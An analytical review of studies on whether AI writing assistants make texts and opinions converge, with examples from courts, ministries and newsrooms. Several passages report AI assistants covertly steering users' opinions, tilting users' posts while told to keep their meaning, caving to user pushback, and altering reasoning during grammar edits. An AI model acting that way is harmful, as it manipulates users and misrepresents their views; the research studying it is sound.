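Asking the models for different arguments helps more than one would expect from the headline figures. With that instruction, the share of unique main arguments within one model's set rose to 45 percent for GPT-5.5, 58 percent for Claude and 82 percent for Gemini, compared with 65.3 percent for the human writers. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models now made the hand-washing argument, and four made the one about advertising. The cultural, religious and suburban arguments each came from only one model. The models also made arguments that no human writer had made, such as that the obsession with sterility isolates people from one another.

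A typical model recovered 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments in a debate, which Kim and colleagues present as a partial success at best. But a second group of people would also miss much of what the first group wrote. If 65 percent of human arguments have no match among up to four other writers, more than half would probably have no match among five or six new writers. Two panels might overlap more than this implies, since editors choose each panel's members to differ from one another. Even so, one model asked for variety seems to cover a human panel's arguments about as well as another human panel would.

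That would help a judge working alone, because the assistant could suggest more arguments than the judge would have thought of unaided. Pooling all five models' sets raised the coverage to 73.9 percent, although the pool also contained five times as many essays as a single set. It included 98.1 percent of the arguments that several human writers had made and 67.8 percent of those that only one had made. The pool would therefore work well as a checklist of familiar points, but less well as a source of objections that only one person would raise.

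The request affects the main argument more than the supporting reasons or the strength of the stance. With it, only 22.9 percent of supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0 percent for humans. The share of strong stances rose only slightly, from 63.4 to 66.4 percent. Users also have to make the request themselves, and a ministry lawyer on a deadline will more likely ask for one draft than for nine incompatible ones.

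Training may also have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues gave pairs of essays to six automatic evaluators, some of them trained on human preferences. All six tended to favor essays with common arguments over those with unique ones. When people had written the essays, the common argument won in 59 to 75 percent of debates, depending on the evaluator. Training a model to score well with such evaluators would push it further toward common arguments. The experiment doesn't show that any company has done this with the models in the study.

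### Whether a different vendor helps

The debate essays give some reason to doubt that a court and a ministry would stay independent by buying their assistants from different companies, since the five models came from five companies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested the same idea on a wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. The study covered more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

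Jiang and colleagues measured how similar responses were by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists. Identical texts score 1, and responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from competing companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

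Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that responses to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. They therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The lower end of the range of similarity between different vendors' models is thus about what different ideas would produce. However, the same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains after this correction.

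They also re-examined the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the responses and the weaver in 13.6 percent. The responses also included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer images, even though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. A suitable prompt can draw out the less common answers without retraining, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety.

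Neither group asked people for metaphors, and most people might well have said "river" too. The debate essays are stronger evidence because they include a human comparison, in which models from different vendors converged far more than human writers did.

In the studies of Colombian law and of agreement among ten models described earlier, the models shared many of their errors, but not all. Shared errors are what matter for the three checks, and similar essays alone do not prove them. A court that chooses a different vendor from the ministry's therefore gets some protection, but much less than one would expect from two separate companies, and probably less than it would get from a clerk who reads the statute without an assistant.

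### What counts as reasonable

Legal questions that leave room for judgment are more revealing than those with a right answer that models can look up or remember. For example, the law may require people to act "reasonably" without saying what that means in hours or dollars. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models from six companies. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving a number and no reasoning. About half of 500 online survey participants answered the same questions, and the other half gave the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one.

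The models' typical answers were broadly similar to people's, but the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. Asked what a city may charge for a permit to hold a demonstration in a public park, they clustered at $50, whereas half of the people gave a price at least $75 above or below the human median. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule. There were exceptions, such as the question of how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, on which the models disagreed far more than people did.

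That question also had one of the largest differences in median answer, with 90 days for the models and 10 for people. The models' answers also allowed a longer wait before a criminal trial (12 weeks against 6) and let employers bar former staff from working for competitors for longer (12 months against 6). Patel and colleagues see a possible tilt toward government and corporations, which, if real, is a source of correlated error.

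The evidence for a tilt toward the government is still thin. Ninety days is the period US law sets for removing a person after a final order, so the models may have repeated a rule they had learned. They also set a lower price than people did for the demonstration permit, which hardly favors the government. Patel and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and they did not choose the questions to detect such a tilt. The human answers came from members of the public, so the study does not show whether judges' answers would vary as much, and many judges might also say 24 hours.

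Other research, however, indicates that language models do not interpret texts as people do. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes this research, in which a student named Chen sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to see whether they could stand in for the "ordinary reader" of a legal text.

### Precedent, sympathy and prosecution

Language models have been directly compared with judges on one case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges did the reverse. Students who had taken part in the same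 experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried changing the prompt but could not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges.

Many people would prefer the model's behavior, since sympathy for a defendant is a doubtful reason to depart from the law. But sympathy can also make a judge pause over a case that looks simple on paper. If the judge's assistant and the ministry's assistant both disregard how an order affects the person before the court, neither draft will prompt anyone to ask whether the precedent fits.

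Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 frontier models play jurors in controversial US criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Defendants' statements affected the verdicts, so a result from one case and one older model is not enough to conclude that language models ignore sympathy. But an emotional appeal could backfire, apparently because the simulated jurors took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency.

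Prosecutors' memos are a more worrying example, because prosecution and defense are supposed to check each other. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos on whether to prosecute. They started from 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offenses and varied the suspects' names and race. They also wrote a flawed version of each report, with flaws ranging from a minor inconsistency to a serious breach of the suspect's constitutional rights. The prompts came from either a prosecutor or a defense lawyer and gave either little or much detail about the task.

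The model consistently favored prosecution, even when the evidence was weak, when the police had violated the constitution, or when the prompt came from the defense. The researchers had expected racial bias but found none. They suggest that the model may have learned to favor prosecution from court records. Most US criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so the prosecutor's version of events dominates the written record.

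The result for defense lawyers is weaker than it sounds. Those prompts were meant to reveal what the defense should expect the prosecutor to do, so a memo that predicts charges might just be a good prediction. The failure to give proper weight to constitutional violations is harder to explain this way, and it closely resembles the oversight about legal power in the protest example. The experiment also used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old and much weaker than the models in the debate study. Pulvino and colleagues argue that newer models will have defaults of their own, which is plausible, but their experiment cannot show that newer models still lean toward prosecution.

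### When two advocates argue

A judge hears both sides, which ought to limit the influence of any default. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how models respond to opposing arguments, using 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

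The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits counted, each advocate would win about half the time. But the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to 90 percent of trials, depending on which model was judging, and in 66 to 79 percent when the judge was a large commercial model. Swapping the order of the two arguments changed the large commercial models' decisions in 11 to 18 percent of trials. Each of these models still significantly favored one party in at least 11 of the 15 cases, whoever argued for it.

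Suttle and Lillis also gave each model a one-sided argument against its original conclusion, and in this test the choice of vendor made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11 to 18 percent of trials when the argument came without any reminder of that conclusion, and in 55 to 66 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 switched less often when its earlier answer was in view.

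An assistant that gives in to its users may keep their conclusions different. In the protest example, the ministry's lawyer could push it to defend the order, and the civil liberties group's lawyer could push it to attack the order. But it would then stop offering either lawyer objections. Judging by the position-guided essays, two users on the same side would also still receive many of the same reasons.

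The models may also rate arguments by similar standards. Models acting as judges consistently ranked GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so there is no settled human standard to compare the models with. Still, if models from different companies share standards that lawyers don't, a second company's model is a weaker check on the first one's draft than a colleague is.

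All these tests treated the model's output as final, whereas in a working court, newsroom or ministry a person decides whether to use it. A prosecutor, for example, can read the police report and discard the model's memo. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in a Canadian legal magazine, applies the findings on argument collapse to judgments and argues that the risk is far greater for a judge who edits an AI draft than for one who uses AI only to check grammar. The tests show which arguments and answers the tools tend to produce, but not how closely a professional with access to the full file would follow them.

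## Experiments on whether AI help makes different writers' texts alike

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI assistants, which give different users similar answers, make those users' texts more alike. They ask people to write on the same question, give some of them AI help, and compare how much the texts vary within each group.

### How researchers measure the differences

The simplest measures compare wording. A common one, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and turns its length into a score between 0 and 1. "The minister had power to make this order" and "The minister had no power to make this order" contradict each other but score 0.94. "Parliament never authorized this" makes almost the same point as the second sentence but scores only 0.15 against it.

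Embeddings compare texts by meaning, so they work better when texts paraphrase each other. But two embeddings may differ because of topic, tone or argument, and you can't tell which from the score. Embedding models also differ in how widely their scores are spread, so a similarity of 0.5 in one experiment may mean the same as 0.8 in another.

Counting distinct arguments comes closest to measuring what matters for a court or a newspaper. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had a language model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then grouped similar points and divided the number of groups by the number of points. The result depends heavily on how similar two points must be to count as a match. For essays that people wrote alone, the share of distinct points ranged from 98 percent under a strict definition to 54 percent under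 a loose one. The count also gives every point equal weight, so an argument that should decide a case counts no more than a minor one.

Varied vocabulary is a poor guide to whether texts are becoming alike, because each text can use more varied words while growing more similar to the others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* examined 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction and concluded, largely because their vocabulary had become more varied, that the prose had not homogenized. Its most direct measure, how much phrasing different papers share, rose from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had returned to its historical level by 2026. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that grades can miss convergence too, because a teacher who marks essays only for quality cannot see them becoming alike.

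### The founding experiments

Padmakumar and He hired 38 people with experience in writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. The writer produced one alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. With either model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten for each question in each condition.

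With either model, the writers accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions they requested, and about a third of the final text came from the model. The average overlap between essays' key points was 0.1536 when people wrote alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8 percent, was statistically significant. InstructGPT also lowered the share of distinct key points, from 79 to 74 percent at one setting of the measure.

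InstructGPT's extra training is the most likely cause, since the writers used both models equally. Its five suggestions overlapped with each other almost twice as much as GPT-3's did. The phrases that writers typed themselves were no more repetitive than when they worked alone, so the loss of variety came from the text they accepted rather than from a change in how they wrote. Padmakumar and He caution that repeated use might change how people write, since each essay took only about 15 minutes.

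A second experiment showed that the same help can improve each text while making the texts more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. About a third worked alone, a third could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story seemed) by 9.0 percent. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and close to zero for the most creative.

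Stories in the groups with AI access were also more similar to one another, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale when writers could get one AI idea and 0.72 points when they could get five. These increases are 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range of scores among people who wrote alone. Other papers sometimes quote those percentages as increases in similarity, which makes the effect look about ten times as large. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, since each writer benefits from the ideas but readers get a narrower range of stories. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring firms faced a similar conflict between individual and joint interests.

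Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether a shared assistant makes two different groups' writing more alike. They recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favorite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words at a time. Among participants with autocomplete, the suggestions supplied 53 percent of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42 percent in the Americans'.

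Agarwal and colleagues found that with autocomplete, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The Indian writers moved toward the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved toward theirs, although both shifts were small. Without AI, Indian participants who wrote about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, whereas those with AI more often mentioned sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The assistant reduced grammatical errors about equally in both groups, so corrections alone do not explain the convergence. The results look more statistically significant than they should, because the analysis treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations although only 118 people wrote them.

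The leave email is the task most like office work. Using only the text, a simple classifier correctly classified the writer as Indian or American for 83 percent of the emails written without AI help and 60 percent of those written with it. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55 percent of the AI-assisted emails. The comparison uses few emails, but it suggests that AI help makes writers' styles more alike even when the format is conventional.

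### Light and heavy use

These experiments limited people to short suggestions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes an experiment that let people use a chatbot as they liked. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o-mini and told the other 45 to use no AI. Of the 55, 28 were light users, who said the model had generated less than 40 percent of their text and whose chat records matched this. Light users asked the model for information or criticism, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it write any of the essay. The rest had the model write much of the text.

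The light users' essays varied in meaning about as much as those of people without AI. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster that contained no essay written without AI. These essays used half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with the result as the others and reported struggling just as much to write it.

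Heavy users' essays were also 68.9 percent more likely to be neutral on the question than essays by people without AI, according to another language model that classified each essay as for, against or neutral. This increase is relative, so a rise from 20 to 34 percent of essays would be about that size. This is a change in the essays' conclusions, which neither Padmakumar and He nor Doshi and Hauser measured.

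But the participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Random assignment supports only a comparison of all 55 people with the other 45. If the light users were neutral as often as people without AI, access to the assistant raised the neutral share by about a third overall. Neutrality would be an unusual failing in a judge, because a judgment has to decide the case. A closer parallel is a ministry lawyer whose AI assistant turns a clear warning that an order is unlawful into a balanced discussion of legal risk.

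### Asking only for corrections

A cautious professional might write the whole text themselves and ask the assistant only to tidy it up. To test the effect of this, the researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared their revisions with the students'. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in different directions, while the models' changes were larger and mostly in the same direction.

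One student concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason now counts against its conclusion. Someone reading a legal memo quickly could easily miss an error like that.

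However, the grammar instruction came with the expert's comments, which called for better claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that acted on them was partly following the prompt. When the researchers left the comments out, the average change in meaning was much smaller. On one embedding measure, it fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's "minimal" instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the large changes it produced are weak evidence about light editing. Someone who asks only for grammar corrections therefore runs a much smaller risk than the paper's summary suggests, though checking the reasons afterwards is still sensible.

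### Reviewers with reputations to protect

The same paper also examines professional judgments. Scientists review the papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, and senior colleagues can see the reviewers' names. An AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, classified 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had received one review classified as AI-generated and one that was not, and compared the two reviews of each paper.

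The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews (the difference is given as a full point in the paper's abstract). The criteria differed more than the scores. Human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the results. Neither set of criteria is obviously wrong, but if every reviewer used AI, unclear papers might pass review more easily.

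Both reviews in each pair were of the same paper, so the differences between them can't be explained by AI users reviewing different kinds of work. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been busier or less interested in the paper. The detector also misclassifies some reviews. Even so, this is the best evidence here that people with professional reputations who use AI sign texts that emphasize different things from their colleagues' texts.

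### When AI ideas add variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found that exposure to AI ideas made people's ideas more varied. They asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, each volunteer ranked a set of example ideas. In some conditions all the examples came from earlier participants, and in others ChatGPT had written some of them. Each answer then became an example for the next people in the same condition, in chains of 20.

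When people saw only one another's ideas, their answers became more alike as the chain went on. Including many AI ideas among the examples counteracted this and made the answers more varied overall, whether or not the examples carried an AI label. Including fewer AI ideas had little or no effect. The answers were not more creative on average. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted a human habit of following the group. Something similar could happen in a newsroom where reporters read the same rivals and agency copy, if an assistant suggested angles that none of them had used.

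Doshi and Hauser's result also depended on how the AI ideas were generated. GPT-4 had produced them all from the same kind of prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated that prompt 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 on a 100-point scale. They then invented ten personas with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, and had a model write 30 plots as each of them. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83. People who received these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI, and perhaps slightly more varied when they saw just one plot.

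Personas are an easy remedy, but someone has to make sure that different writers get different ones. A court and a ministry that both use an assistant's default settings would not benefit. Personas may also diversify stories better than legal reasoning, as Kim and colleagues' position-guided essays suggest.

An assistant can also ask questions instead of offering answers. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people who worked with a questioning assistant produced more varied ideas than they had before consulting it, and more varied ideas than people who received a single set of suggestions. Such an assistant might ask a judge which power the minister relied on and let the judge answer.

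### What separates the two sets of results

Reviews that pool many experiments find convergence on average. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results from 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect with a wide margin of error. A larger review of 19 studies by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, described in Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), also found convergence. The effect was strongest when people had to propose solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and was small in data from outside the laboratory. A few studies suggested that the convergence continues after people stop using the tool.

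Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how people used the AI text. An assistant widens the range of views when it adds something the group lacked and narrows it when it replaces what each person would have contributed. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, AI ideas were added to a pool of human ones, and every participant then wrote an answer from scratch. The heavy users in the happiness experiment started from the model's prose, and whatever they didn't change stayed in the essay. It also matters whether everyone receives similar material, as the personas show.

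How much of an AI's text people accept depends partly on their incentives. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, argue that participants in many experiments take the first suggestion to finish sooner. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write sales pitches for a camera. Half could use a chatbot as they liked. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Most people with the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar to one another, but people rarely submitted them unchanged, and their edits restored much of the lost variety.

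Among participants with AI, those who could earn the originality bonus wrote more varied texts, though this effect was less certain for the stories than for the pitches. They kept consulting the chatbot but copied less of its text. By most measures, AI-assisted texts were still more alike than texts people wrote alone, and the bonus slightly lowered technical quality. Participants who knew AI tools well relied on them more and produced more similar texts, which weakens the idea that professionals' texts will become less alike as they gain practice with AI.

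### From paid essays to judgments, news reports and memos

Most of the participants were online workers who earned a few dollars for less than an hour's work. An essay about happiness can go in almost any direction, but a judgment has to set out the facts, the parties' arguments and the law, and the relevant authorities are much the same whoever writes it. A ministerial memo follows a template and often defends a policy the minister has already chosen. A news report depends on what the reporter found out. Such texts overlap heavily even without AI, so an assistant has less variety to reduce.

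The same overlap could hide a serious loss. Suppose ten judges each write 10,000 words on the protest order, and five of them spend 500 words on whether the minister had the power to make it. If an assistant led those five to omit the question, only 5 percent of their text would disappear, and the average similarity between the judgments might barely change. Researchers would have to count how many judgments raise that ground to detect the loss.

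An assistant can be one input among many for a judge who hears opposing arguments, as in the experiment with everyday objects, unless it also summarizes those arguments or writes the draft. There is little experimental evidence about such choices. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), researchers have mostly studied people who write with AI suggestions and have rarely varied the stage at which the human contributes. Birss, who shows Copilot a judgment only after finishing it, works quite differently from the heavy users in the happiness experiment.

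The professions also have different incentives. Reporters gain from stories that nobody else has, so newspapers may resist convergence better than the experiments suggest. Courts and ministries value consistency and speed, and judges aren't rewarded for originality. The risk of being overturned on appeal gives judges a reason to be correct, and an assistant's conventional answer will often look like the safest one.

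In Agarwal and colleagues' data, autocomplete made Indian and American texts more similar to each other by 0.44 standard deviations, but made texts within the two groups more similar by only 0.26 and 0.33. This may be the most relevant result for checks between institutions, because the shared assistant reduced differences between the groups more than differences within them. However, the groups were nationalities, and they wrote about food and festivals. None of these experiments gave people with opposing jobs, such as a government lawyer and a newspaper editor, the same assistant and the same order to examine.

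## Experiments on whether an assistant changes its user's opinions

The third step in the argument behind the general worry is that people's views follow what they write with an assistant. Otherwise, the assistant's influence ends with each text. Researchers have tested this by giving people an assistant that argues for one side and then asking them what they think.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

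Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock discussion site about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers secretly added an instruction to the model's prompt, telling it to explain why social media is good for society in one group and why it is bad in the other. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86 percent supported the intended view.

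Another 500 people labeled the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. The supportive assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence argued that social media is good, and the critical one roughly doubled the odds of the opposite argument. Haste explains part of this effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistants moved the average opinion in a post by 0.38 among people who finished within 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote on average 63 percent of their sentences without any accepted text, and one in four never accepted a suggestion.

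In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the supportive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The supportive assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These are small effects. If you picked one person at random from the supportive group and one from the control group, the first would hold the more favorable view about 56 percent of the time.

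Few people noticed the slant. Among those whose opinion the assistant's suggestions supported, 10 percent said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose opinion they contradicted. Only about a fifth of the second group thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues asked for participants' opinions only after the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. They also asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand. The assistants had slightly shifted those answers too, so some people may have remembered a new opinion as an old one. The control group saw none of the assistants' arguments, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing with an assistant from the effect of reading its arguments.

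### Writing with the arguments, or just reading them

Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, filled both gaps. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data, and reported them in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favor testing. A third group read the model's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without the assistant. In the final survey, the researchers hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

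People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"), according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the average change was about the same as if half the people had moved one step. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the assistant's influence can't come only from showing people arguments that were new to them.

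About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but they still ended up closer to its position than the control group did. This group selected itself, which usually makes the comparison risky, but here the selection probably makes the assistant's effect look smaller. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started out further from its position than the control group.

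In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions, generated by GPT-4, supported the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. People with the assistant moved from their earlier answers toward its position, while the control group did not. Jakesch and colleagues had picked social media as a topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that opinions moved toward the assistant's position on all the topics in the second experiment, including the death penalty, on which many Americans have entrenched views.

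About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

### How a suggestion could change a mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but suggested several possible explanations. People may infer what they think from what they have just written. They may feel uneasy about writing something they did not quite believe, and change their belief to match it. Or they may remember one side's arguments more easily when they take the survey because they have just written them.

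All of these studies start from the finished text, whereas Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined how people write it. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then played back each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking at each point. Suggestions often arrived while a writer was still working out what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Writers began to consider whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of forming their own view. They agreed easily, and several accepted sentences simply because they saw nothing wrong in them. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media and ended up writing about fake news and harassment. Another rejected the suggestions but spent the post arguing against them. The writers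 felt in control because they could always delete a suggestion.

Bhat and colleagues then analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants with an assistant took almost a third of their text from it but finished only about 7 percent sooner, probably because reading suggestions took time. If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were four times as high. In the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures overstate the influence, because the model continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. However, the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, and the two groups wrote about different topics, in line with what each assistant tended to suggest.

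If suggestions steer the sentences that people write for themselves, people who accepted no suggestions could still infer an opinion from their own text, which helps explain why some of them changed their minds. This steering would also mean that the data cannot distinguish inference from unease or memory as the cause, since all three predict a shift after slanted writing. Gradual persuasion fits less well, because the posts in the social media experiment were already slanted in their first sentence.

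Repetition may also matter. The fixed list appeared once, before the writing began, whereas the suggestions came back at every pause, so the two conditions differed in repetition as well as in whether people could put the arguments into their text. Some evidence on repetition comes from a task without writing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgment they saw the answer of a biased AI system. They switched to its answer in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them, and the repeated contact made their own judgments more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging an order about marches, but a professional who drafts with the same tool every day sees its suggestions far more than 300 times.

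### Assistants that nobody set out to bias

These experiments show what a strong slant can do rather than what ordinary tools do, because developers do not normally tell a writing assistant to oppose the death penalty. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford, tested unmodified models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine models short texts people had written on 13 contested topics and asked for a social media post based on each, telling them to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software then scored each original text and the resulting post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

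The models tilted the texts, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The direction was largely similar across models from five developers, so a court and a ministry that use different vendors to stay independent could still have their texts tilted the same way. A model's stated opinion on a topic predicted its tilt only moderately well. On atheism, the models expressed a positive view when asked but made other people's posts more negative. An official who checked an assistant for bias by asking for its opinions could therefore miss the tilt in its edits.

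Part of the tilt may come from tone rather than politics. In one set of topics, which included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, Google's Gemma, the model the researchers describe most fully, moved posts toward support on every topic except atheism. A model that makes everything sound more positive would produce this pattern. The scoring software may also score cheerful sentences as supportive. Eight of the nine models were open, several of them small, and the study involved no human readers. Still, a positive tone can do harm in government if, for example, a lawyer's warning about an order no longer reads as a warning after editing.

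People seldom reject a bad edit, even when they can. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with three political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. An ordinary version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these inputs, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. About 10,000 other people rated the texts without knowing that AI was involved. They judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when AI had helped. These distortions were roughly half as large when the model worked from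 the writer's full paragraph.

This looks like the opposite of what happened in the happiness experiment, where heavy users drifted toward neutral essays. One possible reason is that the input to Röttger and colleagues' models showed which side the writer was on, whereas a chatbot given only an open question has no side to support. If so, the same assistant would give an undecided judge a balanced draft and a ministry lawyer a stronger case than he meant to make.

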